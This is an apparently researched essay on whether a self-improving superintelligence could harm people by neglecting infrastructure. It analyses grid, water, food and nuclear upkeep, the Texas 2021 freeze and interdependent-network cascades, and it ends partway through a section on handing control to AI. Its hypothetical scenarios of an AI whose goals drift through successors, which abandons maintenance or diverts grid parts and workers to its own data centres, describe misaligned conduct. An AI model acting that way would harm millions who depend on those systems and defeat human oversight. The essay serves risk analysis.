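# Would a self-improving superintelligence neglect the infrastructure people depend on?

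## What neglect by a superintelligence would mean

A superintelligent AI could do people great harm through neglect, without attacking them. It could stop maintaining the systems that keep people alive, or take away what people would need to maintain those systems themselves.

Suppose an AI runs the power grid and waterworks for a region of five million people. It forecasts demand, orders spare transformers two years ahead, sends out repair robots and doses the chlorine. It does all this better than the utility's old staff did, so the utility has let most of them go. Then the AI's aims change, perhaps because it designed a successor that doesn't value what the earlier version valued. It stops maintaining the grid and waterworks, without cutting anyone off or otherwise acting against them, and the power stays on for a good while. But nobody orders more chlorine. A pump bearing wears through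 and no robot comes to fix it. A transformer burns out and there is no spare. Some months later, much of the region has neither power nor safe water.

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every kind of thinking. The usual account of how one might arise goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 description of an "ultraintelligent" machine Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far outdid people at all intellectual work could also design better machines than they can. The resulting loop, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) calls such a loop recursive only if gains in a system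 also strengthen its capacity to produce further gains.

Self-improvement is relevant to neglect because it could make an AI too capable for people to check its work or take it over, and because it gives the AI's goals repeated chances to change as each generation sets up the next. An ordinary control program can also stop working and cause a blackout, without any superintelligence or self-improvement. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, expect computerised industries to become so dependent on their computers that switching them off would leave people without food, heating and medication. Engineers can usually restart or replace an ordinary program, but it is much less clear that they could do so with a system far more capable than they are, especially if it resisted.

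Indifference means giving human welfare no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do. An AI that gave human welfare even a little weight would not be indifferent, and if upkeep took almost no effort, that little weight might be enough for it to keep the water running. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) argues that nearly all careful accounts of AI risk locate the danger in indifference rather than malevolence, because expecting a machine to develop hatred unprompted means reading human emotions into it. Eden's examples are an anthill that people destroy while building a motorway and the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction without intending to.

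Those illustrations don't quite show neglect, because in both of them the harm comes from something somebody does, either digging or hunting. Neglect is harm that happens because nobody does the upkeep, which includes operating, repairing, supplying and replacing whatever keeps infrastructure working. A closer comparison is an aquarium whose owner has moved out. The filter clogs even though the owner has nothing against the fish.

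A superintelligence could harm people through attack, side effects or neglect. In an attack, the AI acts against people, either as an end in itself or because they are in its way. In a side effect, it pursues some large project that wrecks the conditions people live in. An extreme case would be building so many solar collectors around the Sun that the Earth goes dark. In neglect, the systems people depend on fail for lack of maintenance. A rough test for neglect is whether people would have been all right if somebody had kept up the repairs. They would have been in the region with the failing waterworks, but no amount of pump maintenance would help under a darkened Sun. The distinction matters because the defences differ. Stocks of spare parts, trained crews and manual controls might fully protect people from neglect, but they would be little use against an AI that was trying to kill people.

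### Withdrawal and diversion

Neglect can happen in two ways. In withdrawal, an AI that was doing the upkeep stops, as in the case above. In diversion, an AI takes the power, materials or labour that upkeep needs. Suppose instead that human crews still run the grid, but the AI has bought every large transformer that factories can make for the next three years to power its own data centres, and has hired away half the line workers to install them. The remaining crews know what needs doing but don't have the parts or the people to do it.

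An AI's withdrawal can only hurt people who have come to rely on it. If a town's own engineers run its waterworks, and still have the money, parts and electricity to do it, the town will have water however indifferent the AI is, just as it would if the AI didn't exist. Withdrawal becomes dangerous when people have already given up the staff, skills or spare parts they would need to do the job themselves, usually for the good reason that the AI did it better.

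Diversion can do harm even when people still do the upkeep themselves, if they lose the means to do it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the related point that an AI takeover requires no hostility or consciousness, only a conflict between the AI's objectives and people's, for instance over who gets energy and computing power. Such a conflict could leave a power grid without parts while people were still operating it. Neglect therefore harms nobody as long as people do the upkeep and keep the resources they need for it.

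Diversion and side effects are sometimes hard to tell apart. If an AI takes so much river water for cooling that a city's treatment works run dry, the harm could be described as either. For most purposes, diversion is the better description if returning the inputs and finishing the repairs would end the harm.

### The five conditions

For neglect to become a catastrophe, all of the following have to hold:

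1. People depend on infrastructure that fails without constant upkeep.
2. The upkeep passes from people to AI. (For diversion a weaker version will do: the AI gains control of what the upkeep consumes.)
3. The AI becomes indifferent to people, or it halts, meaning that it ceases to act in the world, through a fault or by its own choice.
4. The AI has no reason of its own to keep the systems running. An AI whose computers draw on the regional grid has a motive to mend the grid whatever its attitude to the residents. A self-sufficient AI, with machines and industry that maintain and multiply it without any human labour, may not have that motive.
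5. People can't take the systems back and repair them before shortages kill on a large scale.

The disaster follows only if all of these conditions hold. A region with idle but competent repair crews has a bad month. An indifferent AI that needs the grid keeps at least the parts it uses running. An AI that has halted automatically meets the fourth condition, because it doesn't act on any reasons.

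Since all five must hold, the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely link, and it will usually be a good deal less likely than that. Write $D$, $T$, $I$, $N$ and $R$ for dependence, transfer, indifference or halting, no reason of the AI's own, and no timely recovery. The probability of the whole is

$$P(D) \cdot P(T \mid D) \cdot P(I \mid D,T) \cdot P(N \mid D,T,I) \cdot P(R \mid D,T,I,N)$$

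where each bar means "given that the conditions after it already hold". If each of the five factors were 0.8, the product would be about 0.33. If each were 0.5, it would be about 0.03. (These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic; they are not estimates.) It is easy to find every step of a story plausible and then to find the story as a whole about equally plausible, which is a mistake.

The opposite mistake is to estimate each condition separately and multiply the results as if the conditions were independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the upkeep passes to AI. If it does, human skills lapse, and the chance that people fail to recover the systems in time is 80%. Otherwise, that chance is 10%. The overall chance of failed recovery is then 45%, and multiplying 0.5 by 0.45 gives about a 23% chance that transfer and failed recovery occur together. The correct figure is 0.5 times 0.8,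 or 40%. Errors like this can compound across five conditions.

Meeting one condition may also make another less likely. The more of a grid an AI operates, the more likely it is that its own machines draw power from that grid, so a thorough handover may make the AI more likely to have a reason to keep the grid running. Some causes also affect several conditions at once. Very fast self-improvement, for example, could hurry the handover and leave less time to check what the new systems value and for people to recover. Estimating the probability of the whole chain therefore requires estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

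### From Forster's Machine to the risk classifications

The idea is much older than AI research. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, light, music and conversation. Nobody alive understands all of it. A Mending Apparatus makes repairs, and a committee handles complaints. First the music develops faults, then the beds stop arriving when people call for them, and the committee eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. People get used to each new defect until the Machine stops and those who live inside it die.

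Forster's plot contains most of the chain: dependence, a complete transfer, a halt, and a population that can no longer fix anything. It has no superintelligence, and no indifference in the sense used here, because the Machine has no aims that could move elsewhere. A few outcasts who live on the surface without the Machine are unharmed when it stops, as one would expect if a system's withdrawal hurts only the people who rely on it.

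A century later, researchers began to classify the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy sorted dangerous AI by whether the danger arises before or after deployment and whether its cause is internal or external. In 2017 Barrett and Baum proposed fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back through the failures, including failures of protection, that had to combine to produce it. The five conditions above fit naturally into such a diagram. Towards the end of the decade, Turchin and Denkenberger arranged several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose agency is involved. Their scheme includes catastrophes that an AI causes by not acting, and their scenarios include an AI that ignores humanity and one that halts while it controls critical infrastructure. Inclusion in a taxonomy is weak evidence that something will happen. Turchin and Denkenberger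 leave the relative probabilities to future work, though they call late-stage halting both underexplored and improbable.

### Self-improvement in late 2026

AI systems already speed up AI development, though people still direct the work. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It found that since October 2025 the models' scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted by The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding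 Up the Teams Building AI* that the growth estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the findings.

Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how broadly the term is defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, applies it to any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, and by that definition it has begun. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. The evidence for a loop that runs without people is weaker. The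 Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Wen reviewed the wider literature in September and found systems that improve how they improve in limited settings, but none that does so at a reliably accelerating rate. That could change quickly, as METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the coming year.

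## How much upkeep modern infrastructure needs and how it fails

Infrastructure needs upkeep on very different timescales. A power grid has to match supply to demand within seconds, a water plant needs chemicals every few weeks, and a buried pipe can go fifty years without maintenance. If all of this work stopped at once, electricity would probably fail within hours or days, and most of the water supply and much of the food supply would fail as a result. If the work only got worse, the same systems could keep running, though poorly, for years.

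### Electricity

A grid can store only a small part of the electricity it carries, so power stations have to generate it at almost exactly the rate customers use it. Operators can tell whether the two match from the grid's frequency. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the continent's grids, compares a grid to a single large machine in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), because all the generators turn in step. The frequency is the speed of that machine, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. It rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when supply is short.

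Suppose a large power station suddenly fails.

1. The remaining generators make up the missing power from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.
2. Within seconds, governors, which are speed controls on the generators, raise their output. Electric motors also draw a little less power as the frequency drops.
3. Over the next few minutes, a control computer adjusts selected power stations to bring the frequency back to normal. Under the NERC rule set out in *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1, for RM16-13 NOPR*, the computer has to collect its data at least every six seconds, and staff have 45 minutes to report that they can no longer calculate the imbalance.
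4. Operators start extra power stations, or call on customers who have agreed to use less, so that there are reserves for the next failure.
5. If supply is still short, operators order local utilities to cut off some customers, ideally in rotation. Engineers call this load shedding.
6. If the frequency falls too fast for people to act, automatic switches called relays disconnect customers in blocks.

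Generators also have their own relays, which disconnect them if the frequency stays low for too long, because running at the wrong speed can damage a turbine. Disconnecting protects the turbine but makes the power shortage worse, which can cause more generators to disconnect until none are running. Engineers then have to restart the grid without outside power, which is called a black start.

Most of the fast steps are automatic, so on a calm day a grid might run for some hours without any people, but it probably wouldn't run for long. Every day, staff forecast the next day's demand, decide which power stations will run, arrange their fuel and send crews to faults. Over weeks and months they inspect equipment, test relays and cut back trees. In August 2003, overgrown trees touching power lines in Ohio helped start a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Over decades, utilities replace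 transformers and rebuild lines. The American electric power industry employs roughly 400,000 people to do all this, of whom more than 100,000 install and repair lines.

If everybody stopped work, the first failure would probably be a mismatch between electricity supply and demand, as demand drifted away from what the running power stations could produce. Gas-fired stations would be especially vulnerable because most store little or no gas on site and rely on a pipeline to deliver it as they burn it.

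### The Texas freeze of February 2021

Texas came within five minutes of a possible total blackout on 15 February 2021, according to the official inquiry, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC. Demand on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) had reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts the evening before. Power stations began to fail in the cold from about 10 p.m. that night, and within three hours the grid had lost roughly another 6,000 megawatts of generation.

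ERCOT's operators ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of power cuts at 1:20 a.m., but power stations kept failing faster than the operators could cut demand. The operators ordered another 3,000 megawatts of cuts at 1:50. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on the relays of many generators. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was still running. The operators ordered 3,500 megawatts of further cuts at 1:55. The frequency fell as low as 59.304 hertz and stayed below 59.4 for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. By shortly after 2 a.m. it was back to normal, and the operators had cut off 10,500 megawatts of demand.

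The near miss was real, but nobody knows whether the grid was "4 minutes and 37 seconds from total collapse". Some of it might have stayed up even if the timer had run out, and FERC and NERC describe a total blackout only as a possibility. As a further defence, relays were set to disconnect the first block of customers, 5% of demand, at 59.3 hertz. The frequency stopped falling 0.004 hertz above that, close enough for a few of the relays to trip anyway. The inquiry said that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread if the full block had been disconnected.

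Failures in the gas and power systems also made each other worse. Gas wells and processing plants froze, so gas-fired power stations ran short of fuel. With less electricity available, operators had to cut off customers, including gas facilities that nobody had listed as critical. Those facilities then produced less gas. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana reached its lowest point on 17 February, at less than half its January average.

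The cold started the crisis before this loop began. Wells began to fail around 7 February, a week before the load shedding. Across the whole region the storm affected, freezing caused 44% of power station failures, and fuel problems, mostly involving gas, caused 31%. The loop certainly existed, but FERC and NERC could not establish how much of the lost gas production was due to load shedding, because the weather was also cutting power to gas facilities.

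More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most in connection with the outages, from hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. Burst pipes and power cuts lowered water pressure, and over 14 million people had to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and then had to cut power to its own water pumping stations.

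Poor upkeep was a large part of the cause. Regulators had recommended winter protection for power stations after a similar freeze in 2011. In 2021, 81% of the freeze-related failures happened at temperatures above the minimum at which owners had said their equipment could operate. The failure was partial and lasted a few days, in a rich state with every repair crew at work and help available from outside. A long outage without those advantages would be much deadlier, but we can't estimate its toll by simply scaling up the 210 deaths, because many of them depended on the cold.

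### Water and sewage

A water utility has to pump and disinfect continuously. Its staff test the water every day, clean the filters by running water backwards through them, and mend pipes, which break roughly 700 times a day across the United States and Canada. Trucks bring chlorine and other chemicals every few weeks. Pumps last perhaps 15 or 20 years, and pipes 50 to 100. Somewhat more than 100,000 operators run American water and sewage plants, which is few for about 50,000 community water systems. A village may have one operator who also does other jobs.

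If all the work stopped, the loss of electricity would normally end the water supply before a lack of chemicals or repairs did. Water towers can maintain pressure by gravity for perhaps a day, but pumps have to refill them. When the pressure falls, dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks in the pipes, which is why utilities tell people to boil water even while the taps still run.

Sewage mostly flows downhill, but low-lying areas need pumps to lift it. Without power, the chambers at these pumping stations can fill within hours, and sewage then backs up into buildings or spills into rivers, some of which supply drinking water to towns downstream. Treatment plants rely on bacteria that need a constant supply of air. If the blowers that provide it stop for a few days, many of the bacteria can die, and a new population may take weeks to grow.

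### Jackson, Mississippi

Jackson's water system failed in August 2022 after people had neglected it for years. State surveyors had been finding faults since at least 2015. According to SuperTalk's *EPA places blame on Mississippi health department for Jackson's 2022 water crisis*, they had found by 2021 that some treatment processes weren't working properly, equipment was broken or missing, there was no usable backup source, and the system couldn't supply water in a power cut.

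Record rain then caused flooding. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the US Environmental Protection Agency's internal watchdog, the flooding changed the flow at a reservoir, and the treatment plant could no longer make drinkable water or maintain pressure. Tens of thousands of customers had no running water. The Hill's *EPA faults Mississippi state communications on water risks ahead of Jackson crisis* reports that 150,000 people had no drinking water.

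Several institutions had a chance to prevent the water crisis in Jackson, Mississippi. *EPA watchdog lays out blame in Jackson, Miss., water crisis* (Willson, 2024) reports that the inspector general blamed the city for not maintaining the system and a state agency for being slow. According to the Associated Press, the state health department didn't consistently record the defects or tell the city about serious ones. The EPA Office of Inspector General also found that the state didn't offer flexible loans to poorer communities, including Jackson, until after June 2021. Grist reports that the city and the state blamed each other for years and that neither accepted full responsibility.

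Judging by Jackson, a water system can survive bad maintenance for a long time. At least seven years passed between the first of those surveys and the August 2022 failure, although the system had also broken down in 2021. But staff kept dosing, pumping and patching throughout, so this is weak evidence of how long a plant would last if all the work stopped. A flood triggered the 2022 failure, which is probably typical, because neglect uses up the margin a system needs to withstand bad weather. Jackson could also get help from the rest of the country. Volunteers were still handing out bottled water there in early September, and nobody would have been bringing any if every other city's waterworks had failed too.

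### Food

Some of the work of supplying food is nearly as urgent as running a power grid, although the food supply has no central control room. A modern chicken house holds tens of thousands of birds, and in hot weather they can begin to die within an hour of the fans stopping. Cows need milking about twice a day. Trucks restock supermarkets daily and bring feed to farms every week or so. Farmers plant, fertilise and harvest by the season, and over decades they replace machinery and repair irrigation works. About 22 million Americans have jobs in food and farming, including restaurants, but only about 2.6 million of those jobs are on farms.

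Deliveries would fail before food ran out. By a common rule of thumb, shops hold about three days of fresh food, though the evidence for this is thin and panic buying could empty the shelves in an afternoon. The world has roughly three or four months' supply of grain in storage at the end of a typical season, but milling and delivering it takes fuel, electricity and working roads. Companies keep stocks low because storage costs money. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) argues that people often build fragile systems because they are more efficient, and therefore more profitable, than robust ones.

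### Nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it has shut down, because its fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 7% of full power at shutdown, around 1% an hour later and about half a percent after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day.

Operators watch a nuclear plant's reactor around the clock. They walk through the plant on every shift, test the backup diesel generators about once a month and replace part of the fuel every 18 to 24 months. Over decades they replace large components such as steam generators. An American plant typically has between 500 and 1,000 permanent staff, and takes on hundreds of extra workers for refuelling.

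If the staff left, a nuclear reactor might run until a fault or grid disturbance shut it down automatically. Diesel generators would then power the cooling pumps for about a week on the fuel that American plants usually keep. If the generators didn't start, the plant would have to rely on batteries, which often last less than a day. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami flooded the generators. Fuel in one reactor began to melt within hours, and fuel in two others began to melt over the next few days. Some newer designs can cool themselves for three days without power or operators.

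Neglect could cause a meltdown sooner than any other serious failure except the loss of the grid, but a meltdown may not be the deadliest. At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did. In a general collapse, people near a damaged plant might have to leave home just as food and water were running out everywhere else.

### How long each system would last

Few of these times were observed directly, because nobody has abandoned a modern city's infrastructure as an experiment. Some come from accidents, and others from rules of thumb about how much fuel, water or food people store.

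| System | What stops | Time until serious failure | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid short of power | Cuts in demand | Minutes | FERC and NERC on Texas; well documented, but for a single grid |
| Grid on a calm day | All human work | Hours to days | Inferred from which steps are automatic; uncertain |
| Grid equipment | Repair and replacement only | Months to years, in patches | Depends on storms and spares; very uncertain |
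| Tap water | Electricity | Hours to two days | Usual size of storage tanks; backup generators can extend it |
| Tap water | Chemical deliveries | One to several weeks | Usual stocks; varies widely between plants |
| Tap water | Much of the maintenance | Years | SuperTalk and the EPA Office of Inspector General on Jackson; one case, with a flood as the trigger |
| Sewage in low-lying areas | Electricity | Hours to a day | Usual size of pumping stations; depends on rain |
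| Fresh food in shops | Deliveries | About three days | Rule of thumb with weak evidence |
| Harvests | Fertiliser, fuel and seed | One growing season | Fairly firm, but varies by crop and soil |
| Reactor cooling | Outside power and all backup | Hours to a few days | Fukushima; depends on the design |
| Reactor cooling | Outside power and fuel deliveries | About a week | Usual diesel stocks at American plants |
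| Pools of used nuclear fuel | Cooling and water | Days to weeks | Engineering calculations; depends on the age of the fuel |

The times depend on each other. A waterworks with a month of chlorine but no electricity lasts about a day. Electricity therefore largely determines how long everything else lasts, except the food already in people's cupboards.

### The repair backlog

American infrastructure already has a large backlog of repairs. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) grades it every four years, most recently in its *2025 Report Card for America's Infrastructure* (2025). The overall grade was C, up from C− in 2021 and the highest since grading began in 1998, according to ASCE's *Up from an overall grade of 'C-' in 2021* (2025). The parts that matter most for keeping people alive did worse than some others. Energy fell to D+, according to SmartBrief's *The US just got its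 best infrastructure report card*, and wastewater also got a D+. On ASCE's scale, a D means "poor".

Bringing all 18 categories into good repair would take $9.1 trillion, according to ASCE's *5 key takeaways from the 2025 Report Card for America's Infrastructure* (2025). Governments and companies already plan to spend $5.5 trillion of that, which leaves a gap of $3.6 trillion, according to Equipment World's *U.S. Roads Get "D+"; Bridges a "C*. (ASCE has published both this figure and $3.7 trillion, perhaps because of rounding.) The $9.1 trillion also covers parks, schools and broadband, which could decay for a long time without killing anyone.

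The society's members design and build infrastructure, so they gain when governments spend more on it. Its report card website (ASCE, 2025) has links headed "Take Action" and "Donate". This is a reason to treat the figures as a high estimate, though it doesn't make them wrong.

It is also unclear what the repair backlog implies about how long systems would last without upkeep. Systems in poor repair have less margin, so they should fail sooner if upkeep stops. But American infrastructure has had mediocre grades since 1998, and power and water service continued in nearly all of the country. Much of the work that engineers consider overdue can evidently wait years, but balancing, pumping and delivering have to be done every day, and the report card doesn't measure how long a system would last without that daily work.

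### A model of two networks that depend on each other

Interdependent systems, like those in Texas, may fail differently from single ones. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied this with a simple model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010. The model has two networks, which could be power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer, which in turn needs that station. Within each network, random links connect the nodes (the stations or computers).

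When some power stations fail at random, their computers fail too. Some of the surviving computers then lose their links to the main body of their network, and the model counts any node outside the main body as failed. Their power stations fail in turn, which cuts off more power stations and causes more computers to fail. The failures stop when the remaining main body is connected in both networks, or when no main body is left.

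The mathematics is short enough to check. Let $k$ be the average number of links per node and $p$ the fraction of nodes that survive the initial removal. For a single random network, the fraction $S$ that still works in the end satisfies

$$S = p\,(1 - e^{-kS})$$

because a node has to survive and also have a link to the working part, and the bracket is the chance of such a link. With two networks, a node has to have that link in both, so the bracket appears twice:

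$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2$$

For a single network, the right-hand side is roughly $pkS$ when $S$ is small. The equation has a nonzero solution only if $pk$ is greater than 1, so the network fails when $p$ drops below $1/k$. The working part shrinks smoothly to zero as $p$ falls to that value.

With two networks, the right-hand side for small $P$ is roughly $pk^2P^2$, which is much smaller than $P$. A small working part therefore can't sustain itself. To find the smallest $p$ that allows a large one, write $u = kP$ and rearrange:

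$$kp = \frac{u}{(1 - e^{-u})^2}$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at $u = 1.2564$. The threshold is therefore $2.4554/k$, as Buldyrev and colleagues find in the body of their paper (the abstract has 2.445, apparently a misprint). At the threshold, a fraction $1.2564/k$ of the nodes still works, and just below it none do.

With four links per node, a single network breaks up at $1/4 = 0.25$, so it can lose up to 75% of its nodes. The pair breaks up at $2.4554/4 = 0.614$, after losing only about 39%. Solving the two equations for different losses gives:

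| Nodes removed at random | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The pair looks only moderately worse until shortly before it collapses. Raising the share removed from 38% to 40% cuts the share still working from 37% to zero. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reports more generally that isolated networks break down gradually, while interdependent ones can collapse abruptly.

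To model neglect, we can treat the removed nodes as faults that nobody has repaired. Suppose 1% of the remaining nodes fail each month (a made-up figure) and each has four links. The single network would last about eleven and a half years and the pair about four. Someone monitoring the share of nodes still working would also get much less warning before the pair failed.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that interdependent networks are more vulnerable to random failures when they have a few very well-connected hubs than when all their nodes have similar numbers of links. This is because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. In a single network, such hubs usually improve resistance to random failures.

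Real grids differ from the model in several ways, and most of them make an abrupt collapse less likely:

- Real dependence is partial. A control centre has batteries and a generator, and crews can operate many substations by hand. Later models, such as *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), let some nodes work without the other network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, whose paper appears among the references of *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), found that weakening the dependence enough makes the collapse gradual again.
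- A section of the grid that has lost contact with the rest isn't necessarily dead. If it has its own generators and can balance them, it can keep running as an island.
- The model has no repairs, so it describes an abandoned network better than one with crews.
- Real grids can also fail in ways that the model leaves out. Texas nearly lost its grid because of a shortage of power, while the lines connecting its power stations were mostly intact. Power can also overload a line and shift onto its neighbours, which then overload in turn.

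The last difference means a real grid can collapse after losing far less than 39% of its parts. The model is good evidence that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one, but it gives little indication of where the threshold is for any actual grid, and the four-year figure is not a forecast.

### The case that infrastructure is sturdier than it looks

Engineers design infrastructure on the assumption that parts of it will fail. ERCOT keeps enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of its two largest generating units at once. Links between grids also help. During the freeze of February 2021, the two grid operators to the north and east of Texas also lost a lot of generation, but between them they imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from regions with milder weather. They had to cut off customers for hours, while ERCOT, which can import only about 1,200 megawatts, had to do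 so for nearly three days.

Many people depend less on large systems than city dwellers do. More than 20 million American households have their own wells, though most of those wells have electric pumps. Around 700 million people worldwide have no electricity, so a blackout can hurt them only indirectly, for example through higher food prices or medicine shortages.

The most impressive recoveries of power grids have happened during wars. In Hiroshima, crews restored electricity to some areas the day after the atomic bomb and to about 30% of the surviving homes within two weeks, although the rest waited until around November. In October 2022, Russia began large-scale missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power system. On 23 November, strikes disconnected every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control and most of the country lost power, but crews reconnected the plants within days. Ukraine has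 since kept its damaged grid running with repairs, donated equipment, imported electricity and scheduled power cuts. Since grids can survive deliberate attack, neglect might seem a smaller threat.

But in all of these wartime cases people were working hard on repairs, and that work is exactly what neglect removes. Redundancy depends on it more than it may appear to. Take a pumping station with two pumps, either of which can do the whole job, and suppose that each fails about once every two years. If a crew always mends a broken pump within a week, both pumps will be out at the same time about once a century. If nobody mends anything, the station will last three years on average. (For the first of those years, typically, neither pump will have failed, and nobody using the water would notice anything wrong.)

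The wartime record is strong evidence that people can keep infrastructure running under terrible conditions if there are crews who know the equipment and can get parts. We can infer much less from it about infrastructure without such crews, where spare pumps and generators would mainly delay the first serious outages. That delay would help only if somebody used it to start making repairs.

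## How the upkeep could pass from people to AI systems

People are unlikely to hand the upkeep to AI in a single decision. For a particular job, such as scheduling power stations or dosing chlorine, the handover could go through four stages:

1. AI advises. It forecasts demand or recommends a repair, and a person decides what to do.
2. AI acts with approval. It prepares an instruction, and a person confirms or rejects it.
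3. AI acts alone. People may watch and can step in, but the AI doesn't wait for them.
4. People can no longer do the job. They lack the skills, staff or information to take over, even if they want to.

An AI's authority over a system is separate from people's ability to run it themselves. A utility could let an AI run its pumps and still pay a crew who know how to run them. People can also lose practical control of a job while formally approving every step. An operator who receives 300 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably approve most of them without checking.

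Ordinary automation, such as the relays that nearly disconnected much of the Texas grid in 2021, has acted without human approval for decades. But engineers wrote the rules those relays follow, and can read, test and change them. Handing a job to an AI is riskier if nobody can work out how the AI does it.

### Where power, water and air traffic stand

In late 2026, infrastructure operators use AI much more for forecasting and planning than for direct control. The difference matters for safety because people and reserves can usually make up for a wrong forecast, while a wrong command to a circuit breaker takes effect at once.

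ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data) to forecast how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It is also building a tool to find errors in market prices, some of which its current checks can miss for more than six months. It lists advice during emergencies, such as when to cut off customers, only as a possible future use. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because it is hard to see how the models reach their answers.

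Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) is at a similar stage. Its staff schedule power stations through a largely manual process with 47 steps, according to NESO's *Volta*. The document summarises a £1 million project to find out whether AI could recommend schedules instead. Another project, with Alphabet's Tapestry team, is meant to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The work set out in NESO's *The Volta programme* is still design work, including a system plan and a mock-up of the screen. According to NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026), AI in the control room is meant to aid real-time decisions.

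Optimisation software, which need not involve AI, has gone further. NESO's dispatch platform can now instruct many units together from a list ranked by price. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a plan under which engineers set the limits on a congested part of the grid and an optimiser works within them. This is between human approval and software acting alone, because the engineers needn't consider every choice the optimiser makes.

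California's grid operator is piloting generative AI for managing outages, according to Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that AI adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but remains limited in autonomous real-time control.

It is harder to tell how far water utilities have gone in handing work to AI. Many plants already run for hours with nobody on site, using controllers that follow fixed rules and alert an operator when something goes wrong. Utilities also use machine learning to find leaks and predict pump failures, but nobody seems to have published a good count of how many do. Most small water systems have probably barely begun to hand work to AI.

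Air traffic controllers use software that warns them when aircraft are likely to come too close and suggests a landing order, but the controllers still give the clearances. The collision-avoidance computer on board an airliner is an exception. Pilots must normally follow its instructions over a controller's, and on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can carry them out. The computer is conventional automation, and it takes over only in the last half minute or so before a possible collision. Europe's aviation regulator proposed detailed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them.

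Nine security agencies from seven countries recommend keeping people in charge when AI is added to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, they advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, and to make sure they can go back to older automation or manual control. They also advise that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

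But the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't rule out direct control. CISA and its partners note that some local controllers already run small trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a safe state, so AI may already act alone in a few narrow tasks. These tasks are much narrower than running a region's grid, and people do nearly all the physical repairs.

### Why people might hand over more

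If AI becomes much more capable, keeping people in charge could get expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy and the state this way, even if no AI seizes power or coordinates with other AIs.

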